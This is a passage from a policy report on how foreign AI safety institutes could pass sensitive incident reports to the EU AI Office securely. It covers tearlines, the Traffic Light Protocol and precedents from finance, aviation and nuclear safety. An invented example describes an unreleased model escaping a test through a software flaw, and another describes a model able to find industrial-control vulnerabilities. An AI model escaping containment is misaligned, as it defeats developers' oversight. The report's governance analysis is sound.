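Other members of the AI safety network have fewer options. EUR-Lex's *Agreements on the security of classified information* lists 17 countries, including Canada and Australia but not Japan, South Korea, Singapore or Kenya. It marks the Canadian and Australian agreements as not yet in force, though the page is undated and may no longer be current. The Commission can make a simpler arrangement, by exchanging letters, with countries that lack a sufficiently developed security system. Such an arrangement normally follows an inspection and covers information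 classified no higher than Restricted.

No public evidence shows that anyone has used any of these agreements to share an AI report. The British agreement looks ready to use for moderately sensitive findings, while the American one would suit only a few highly sensitive reports.

### Originator control and tearlines

American intelligence agencies have detailed rules for originator control. *Application of Dissemination Controls*, issued by ODNI, the office that coordinates those agencies, lets recipients share a marked report within their own organisation but requires them to get permission before sending it further or taking investigative, operational or legal action based on it. Under an equivalent rule, the AI Office could not open an investigation based on a foreign report without the sender's permission.

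The originator must review a request within three days and should generally decide within seven. It must answer urgent requests within 24 hours and justify any refusal in writing. The requester can appeal a refusal to the Director of National Intelligence. An EU official could not appeal, because the EU's agreements with Britain and the US provide only for consultations.

These delays can add up. If the AI Office needs seven days to get permission to tell ENISA about a flaw, and ENISA then needs another seven to get permission to tell hospitals, the hospitals would receive the warning two weeks late. ODNI recommends that originators approve likely recipients in advance, which would avoid this delay. Under the British agreement, the two sides can also agree on procedures for releasing whole categories of information.

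There is some evidence that originator control makes people share less. A 2006 newsletter from the US National Security Agency, published by The Intercept in 2018 as *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels*, credits a recent effort to avoid the originator-control marking with a 75% increase in dissemination. It does not show how much of the extra sharing was useful. The newsletter became public only because Edward Snowden leaked it, so it is also an example of classification failing. An undated CIA memo found that users occasionally failed to get clearance before reusing marked reports, so the rule depends partly on users remembering it.

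A **tearline** is a less sensitive version of a report, written so that it can go to more people. The name comes from the line at which a reader could tear off the part suitable for release. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires the facts and judgements to match the original, but allows agencies to leave out sources and methods. An invented example shows the difference:

- Full version: "On 3 March, an unreleased model at Company A in California escaped from a test through an unpatched flaw in Company B's file-transfer software, according to an engineer at A; B plans a fix for 20 March."
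- Released version: "In early March, an unreleased AI model at a US developer escaped from a test through a flaw in another supplier's software; the supplier plans a fix this month."

The AI Office could use the released version to ask the leading American developers whether they had contained their models. An attacker who obtained that version would not learn which software to examine. But the Office could not warn users of the software or identify the developer without asking each company, so the sender should be ready to answer follow-up questions.

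American agencies normally have seven days to answer a routine request for a tearline and 24 hours for an urgent one. The same directive requires most threat reports subject to originator control to include a tearline when they are issued. AI safety institutes should copy this practice. Pistillo and Stix also suggest marking some reports "REL TO AISI" (releasable to AI safety institutes). The marking would help only if it specified whether the AI Office counts as an institute, a regulator or both.

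### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams mostly use a simpler system for information that is sensitive but not classified. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), run by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, has four labels:

- TLP:RED is for the named recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with clients who need the information.
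- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, but not publicly.
- TLP:CLEAR allows anyone to share the information.

The current version also has a stricter form of amber, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which CISA says restricts information to the recipient's organisation. If the British institute sent a warning with this marking, it should specify whether "organisation" means the AI Office or the whole Commission.

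The labels work quickly because they require no clearance or treaty. They protect against misunderstanding between people who want to cooperate, but not against theft or legal demands. FIRST says they include no encryption rules and are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023) adds that they do not change an American law requiring certain agencies to share indicators of cyber threats with each other.

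Governments that support the labels do not promise to follow them in every case. According to the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024), federal agencies respect the labels on voluntarily shared information unless this conflicts with law or policy. *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024), from the White House's cyber office (ONCD), acknowledges that the government needed to explain more clearly how it handles restricted reports. A private group can go further by making the labels a condition of membership. FS-ISAC, an information-sharing body for financial companies, has written them into its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*.

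The protocol's wide use suggests that security teams find it helpful, but there seem to be no good figures on how often recipients ignore a label. The protocol would suit a short warning to the AI Office without technical details, but not a full evaluation report, because the label alone would not block a journalist's request for the report or limit how the Commission uses it.

The EU may eventually get a stronger category of its own. A regulation proposed in 2022, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119*, would give all EU bodies a common level called "sensitive non-classified". The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that a revised draft of one part was on the agenda of the Council's Security Committee on 29 September 2026, so foreign senders should not wait for the new level.

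### Cyber agencies, police and financial supervisors

Pistillo and Stix also point to a working arrangement between CISA and ENISA on sharing information about cyber threats. If an AI incident exposed a software flaw, CISA could use this arrangement to warn ENISA without involving the AI Office. The warning would reach defenders quickly, but the Office might not learn what the model had done. The two agencies do not appear to publish how many warnings they exchange or how useful the warnings are.

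Europol, the EU's police agency, runs a secure messaging network called SIENA, which national police forces and some foreign partners use. A sender can attach a handling code to each message. One code forbids using the information as evidence in court without the sender's permission, and another forbids passing it on without that permission. Police can therefore act on a tip while protecting its source.

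The AI Office could not simply join SIENA, which is for law enforcement, but it could copy the codes. A code meaning "use as a lead, not as evidence" would turn the promise that foreign institutes need into a standard part of every message. Investigators would then have to find other evidence or ask for permission, which may slow a case. SIENA carries well over a million messages a year, which is good evidence that police find it practical but little evidence of how often recipients break the conditions.

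Financial supervisors are the closest comparison, because they can punish the companies they receive information about. Pistillo and Stix list agreements between the US Securities and Exchange Commission and British regulators, and between British and EU authorities. Many securities regulators have also signed a memorandum drawn up by IOSCO, their international association. It allows them to use shared information in enforcement proceedings and requires them to keep it confidential otherwise. They generally need the sender's consent to use the information for other purposes.

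EU financial law also protects foreign senders better than the AI Act does. Under Directive 2014/65/EU, which governs securities markets, authorities may disclose certain information from another member state or a third country only if the authority that sent it expressly agrees. This is a useful precedent for amending Article 78 of the AI Act.

These agreements show that regulators can exchange information even when they have the power to impose fines. But financial supervisors, unlike the British institute, can usually compel companies to provide information. The agreements also do not secure a supervisor's computers, as the theft of emails from the American bank regulator showed.

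### Aviation and nuclear safety

Aviation authorities care more about persuading people to report a flaw than about keeping it secret. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report listed safety events within 72 hours. Their organisation then has 72 hours to notify the authority. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, it must normally send its preliminary analysis within 30 days and the final results within three months.

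The authority may not record the reporter's name in its national database. Member states and organisations may not use the reports to assign blame, and employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes. States may not bring legal proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only because someone reported them, although national criminal law still applies. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a very serious disregard of an obvious risk.

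Removing identities protects reporters but makes follow-up harder, because an analyst who doesn't know which crew or airport was involved cannot easily check an odd detail. The benefit can still be large. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, reports that when Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This is strong evidence that protection encourages reporting, though it does not prove that accidents fell.

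In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. They recovered in time, but the warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island, where a similar sequence led to a partial meltdown in 1979. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency then set up an international system for reporting such events, which it now runs with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

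National coordinators in participating countries write the reports, which explain the causes and lessons of an event. Access to the reports is restricted so that authorities can be candid, but the two agencies also publish general lessons. The system helps other plants avoid known mistakes, but it is unsuitable for urgent warnings because a good report can take months to prepare.

A separate treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, covers emergencies. Countries adopted it in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. A country must immediately notify, directly or through the IAEA, any states that radiation from an accident may affect. It must promptly supply further details, some of which it can provide in confidence. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for anyone to measure how many either system has prevented.

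AI safety bodies could likewise send a short notice within a day and the full analysis separately. Even the short notice could be riskier to share than a nuclear one, because news that a model has escaped through a certain kind of software could help an attacker, whereas knowing that a reactor has failed rarely helps anyone make another one fail.

### Where AI differs

Governments own most of the secrets they exchange under classified-information agreements, but private companies produce most evidence about AI. If the British institute had promised a company to keep its test results within Britain, it would still need the company's consent to send them to the AI Office, even if it classified them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Exchange of Classified Information with the EU* (2021) gives defence suppliers procedures for taking part in classified exchanges. But those suppliers work under government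 contracts, whereas an AI company may have little reason to accept the same burden.

Because the AI Office can fine companies, a reporting system for AI cannot simply copy aviation's. Aviation's protections against punishment mainly help individuals who report honest mistakes. An AI company that reports a dangerous model may have deliberately cut costs on safety, and the Office should be able to act on that. Removing names would also protect an AI company less well than an airline, because there are far fewer AI companies and each is easier to identify.

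Aviation also has settled definitions. EU rules list the types of reportable event, so a pilot in Spain and a controller in Poland can usually tell whether they must report something. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found that the AI industry had not yet settled on norms for what to disclose. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), experts ranked trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security, and the agenda also calls for common terminology.

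In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts and found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. They also found no agreement on whether a report should allow others to reproduce an incident, support a legal case or simply document what happened. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so a full account could include its memory, its messages to other agents and every tool it used. Some of the experts worried that such reports could leak or that attackers could target the reporting system.

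The purpose of a report largely determines how much of this material the recipient needs. Someone trying to reproduce an attack needs nearly all of it, but an official deciding whether to question a company may need only a few sentences. Before choosing what to send, a foreign government should therefore ask the AI Office what it has to decide.

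## One AI incident report passed on securely, step by step

This example is invented. On 1 March 2027, the British AI Security Institute finds that an AI model on general sale can discover a serious flaw in software that controls pumps, valves and machines in thousands of European plants. Company A, an American firm, makes the model, and Company B, a German firm, makes the control software. There is no sign yet that attackers have used the flaw.

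Neither company would have to file an incident report. The model has harmed nobody, so the finding is not a serious incident under the AI Act, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The AI Office would probably learn of the finding only if the institute relayed it. Company A released its model in 2026, so the AI Office can use its full powers. For models on the market before August 2025, those powers start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

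### Three layers

The institute sorts its report, sentence by sentence, into a warning, a regulator's summary and sealed details. The warning contains what the recipient needs on the first day. The summary contains what the AI Office needs to judge Company A's conduct. The sealed details contain anything that would help someone find or exploit the flaw.

| | Warning | Regulator's summary | Sealed details |
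|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Model, kind of harm, severity, contact | Safeguards that failed, corrective measures | The flaw, the prompts, the affected operators |
| Recipients | Named staff at the AI Office and ENISA | AI Office staff who supervise the model | Two cleared AI Office officials, as readers only |
| Channel | Encrypted email, confirmed by phone | Systems approved under the UK–EU agreement on classified information | Reading room at the British mission to the EU in Brussels |
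| Marking | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Official-Sensitive (EU Restricted), for assessing the risk and questioning Company A only | Secret |
| Wider release | 31 March, with the patch | 14 April | Description of the flaw on 14 April; no release of the prompts or operators |
| Deletion | 30 September | 30 September, unless the AI Office gives a written reason to keep it | 30 September for readers' notes and the list of operators; yearly review of the prompts |

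The warning could read: "Company A's model, on sale in the EU, can find a serious flaw in industrial control software. An attack could interrupt essential services. The severity is high, there are no known attacks, and the software maker has been informed." The summary might add that Company A's misuse filter flagged none of the test sessions and that the company has since tightened the filter.

Pistillo and Stix also want protection to increase with the danger, but they would grade each capability as a whole. Sorting a report by sentence instead lets AI Office staff without security clearance read most of it, even when the capability is very dangerous.

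### From triage to audit

In the table, "new" marks a rule designed for this example, with no existing law or published proposal behind it.

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Triage | Graded protection is a published proposal; sorting by sentence is new |
| 2 March | Notice to the two companies | Established practice of coordinated disclosure |
| 2 March | Warning to the AI Office and ENISA | Existing labels; the 24-hour deadline is new for foreign institutes |
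| 5 March | Regulator's summary | Existing UK–EU agreement |
| 9 March | Supervised reading | New for AI reports, with precedents in court and nuclear rules |
| From 2 March | Onward sharing with consent | Existing agreement for the summary; the emergency rule is new |
| 31 March to 14 April | Wider release | New; the 14-day gap comes from the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 30 September | Audit and deletion | The AI Act requires deletion; the fixed date and the outside auditor are new |

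**Triage.** The institute confirms the flaw on its own copy of the software and looks for signs that attackers already know about it. If they do, the institute drops the timetable and helps Company B warn operators at once.

**Notice to the companies.** Company B gets a full description of the flaw, because only it can write the patch. Company A gets the prompts so that it can block similar requests, but not the name of the software. The institute should first ask whether Company B does business in China, where it might have to report the flaw to a ministry within 48 hours. The institute cannot prevent such a report, but it can wait to send the details until Company B's engineers are ready to start work.

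**Warning to the AI Office.** The warning goes out within a day, before anyone fully understands how the safeguards failed. The Frontier Model Forum cautions against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, but a warning this short doesn't require that analysis. The AI Office can immediately ask Company A for its risk assessment, then use the summary it receives three days later to ask more precise questions.

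**Supervised reading.** Two AI Office officials read the test records in Brussels and question the testers. They may not bring phones or take copies. The closest model is the EU General Court's (2016) rules for secret evidence in its own cases. Under these rules, authorised people can read the material only in a special office, where staff log every visit and the computers have no network connection. Nobody may send the material digitally. Court staff can make numbered copies if essential, whereas the British reading room would allow none. When the supplier takes the material back, staff destroy any copies in front of a witness and send the supplier a certificate.

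There is a nuclear precedent for this too. Under a model safeguards agreement published by the Federation of American Scientists, a country can ask international inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to them, provided that they can readily examine it again. The AI Office should insist on the same condition, because its officials may not know what to look for until Company A has answered their first questions.

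Outside testers who work at AI companies face similar problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list safeguards that other industries already use, including document rooms, escorts, staff screening and logs of who opened what. They think these safeguards can probably deal with the security risks, but warn that running them takes up staff time. Software that lets people analyse secret data remotely without seeing all of it might one day replace such rooms, but they say it still needs to become more efficient and easier to use.

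Officials can remember what they read even if they may not copy it, so the two readers should take no part in decisions about fines. This is a small version of the firewall suggested for the whole AI Office. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "clean team" for a similar arrangement inside companies, where people who see confidential information stay out of competitive decisions. The readers leave with a one-page note on whether the records support the summary, including anything in Company A's favour. The institute may remove secrets from the note but may not change its conclusion.

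The General Court's rules allow temporary security clearance in an emergency, for up to six months, after preliminary checks. The AI Office would do better to have several people cleared before the first report arrives.

**Onward sharing.** Suppose ENISA wants to alert water companies in Poland. The institute has already agreed that the warning may go to national cybersecurity teams, so ENISA can send it to the Polish team without asking. ENISA must ask before sharing anything more detailed, and the institute must answer within 24 hours. If it does not answer and lives are in danger, ENISA may also name the affected product. The institute would have to accept this rule in writing on 2 March, because the UK–EU agreement requires written consent.

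**Wider release.** Company B issues its patch on 31 March. Two weeks later it publishes a description of the flaw, and the institute sends the summary to the other members of the network of AI safety institutes. The prompts stay secret because they might work on other models or software, and so does the list of operators, because some plants can install a patch only during a planned shutdown. If there were no patch by 30 April, ENISA could tell operators which product is affected and how to protect it in the meantime.

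**Audit.** An auditor from outside both bodies checks who opened each layer, whether any copies were lost or sent to the wrong place, and whether each step happened on time. The auditor then publishes the delays and rule breaches without the technical details.

### What fewer holders change

Without the layers, the institute might send its full report to the AI Office, which might pass it to one authority in each member state. Thirty organisations would then hold the flaw, including the institute and Company B. In the layered design, only the institute and Company B hold it, but the AI Office should count as a third holder because its two readers know what the flaw is. The table applies the leak model with a yearly risk of 1% for each holder, except in the last row.

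| Chance of a leak before the patch | 3 holders | 30 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Patch after 30 days | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| Patch after 90 days | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| Patch after 30 days, with a yearly risk of 20% at Company B | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The layers cut the risk by about 90% if all holders are equally careful, but only by half if Company B is much less careful than the others. The institute cannot leave Company B out, so helping the company store the report safely may do more good than another restriction on the AI Office.

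The risk model also leaves out attackers who find the flaw without a leak. That danger is serious here because anyone can buy access to Company A's AI model. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 5% a month. The total risk before a 30-day patch is then about 5.2% with three holders and 7.3% with 30. If the patch takes 90 days, the risk with three holders rises to 14.9%. In this example, patching quickly reduces the risk much more than limiting the number of holders.

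### Late warnings and hidden failures

Secrecy could therefore harm the operators it is meant to protect. ENISA learns from the warning that industrial control software is at risk, but a water company cannot act on that without knowing which product is affected. Company B can partly solve this by privately advising its customers to take simple precautions, such as disconnecting the software from the internet, without describing the flaw. But with thousands of customers, the advice would probably reach an attacker, who could then use Company A's model against the right product. Once the patch is seriously late, telling operators more is probably less risky than continued secrecy.

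Secrecy could also hide mistakes. The institute may have overlooked the flaw in an earlier test, or the AI Office may have left the warning unread for a week. Fixed release dates and an outside auditor make such failures harder to hide. However, the auditor relies on logs kept by the two bodies it audits, and both may prefer not to disclose an embarrassing failure.

### A fine based on evidence the company cannot see

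Suppose the AI Office concludes that Company A failed to assess its model's risks and wants to fine it. Company A disputes the facts, and the best proof is in the British reading room.

EU courts have faced a similar conflict over terrorism sanctions. In 2008 the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, annulled a Council decision to keep the funds of the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran frozen. The Council had relied on information from France, which refused to show the judges one passage that the other member states' governments had received. The court ruled that the Council could not base such a decision on information that a member state had provided but would not let the court see. France appealed and lost, according to Agence Europe's *France's appeal against People's Mojahedin dismissed* (2011).

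The Court of Justice's *Kadi* judgment of 2013, available from the legal database BAILII, is closer to the case of a relayed report. The United Nations had put Mr Kadi on a sanctions list in 2001 at the request of the United States. In 2008 the Commission decided to keep his funds frozen, although it had received only a summary of the reasons. The judgment set out several rules:

- The authority must give the person the evidence it relied on, which means at least the summary.
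- The authority cannot use secrecy as a reason to keep evidence from the judges.
- If it does not produce the evidence, the judges decide on the disclosed material alone and disregard any reason that this material cannot support.
- If the judges agree that something must stay secret from the person, a summary may be enough, but they may give the secret evidence less weight.

Both cases concerned frozen funds. Courts would probably be at least as strict about a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so the readers' one-page note would be a poor basis for such a fine.

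The AI Office can avoid most of this problem by using the British finding only as a lead. Under the European Commission's regulation on these proceedings, it can demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record the Office's tests. If Britain lets it use what its readers learned, the Office could repeat the test without showing Company A which software was affected. It would then have its own evidence, which it could disclose once the patch was out. The Office can usually wait for the patch, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine and the flaw may need to stay secret for only a few weeks.

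If the prompts were still essential to the case, the Commission could submit them to the General Court under the rules for secret evidence. Britain would first have to let the Commission take a copy out of the reading room. If the judges then wanted to show the prompts to Company A, the Commission could refuse and take them back, but it could then no longer use them as evidence.

This solution works badly in an emergency. The Commission can order urgent measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if an infringement appears to have occurred and there is a risk of serious damage. It would want to act before the patch, when Britain has the most reason to refuse disclosure. If Company A went to court, the Commission might have only a hurried test of its own to show the judges.

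The sealed records might also help Company A, for example by showing that the model found the flaw in only two of 100 attempts. The readers must record such facts in their note, but they may miss details that Company A's lawyers, who cannot see the records, would recognise as useful to the defence.

### Withholding for trade reasons

The British government might hold back a report about a British company, or delay one about an American company during trade talks with Washington. It might also be unusually quick to relay a finding about a French competitor. To discourage this, the design requires the institute to record a reason for everything it withholds, chosen from a fixed list. The list includes security, police investigations and promises to companies, but not trade. The auditor can check these records, and the AI Office can test any model itself.

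A government could still describe a commercial motive as a security concern, and the auditor might find it hard to prove otherwise. The AI Office could check whether findings about British companies are missing by comparing the reports it receives with the tests the institute publishes, but with only a few reports a year, a suspicious pattern might take years to appear.
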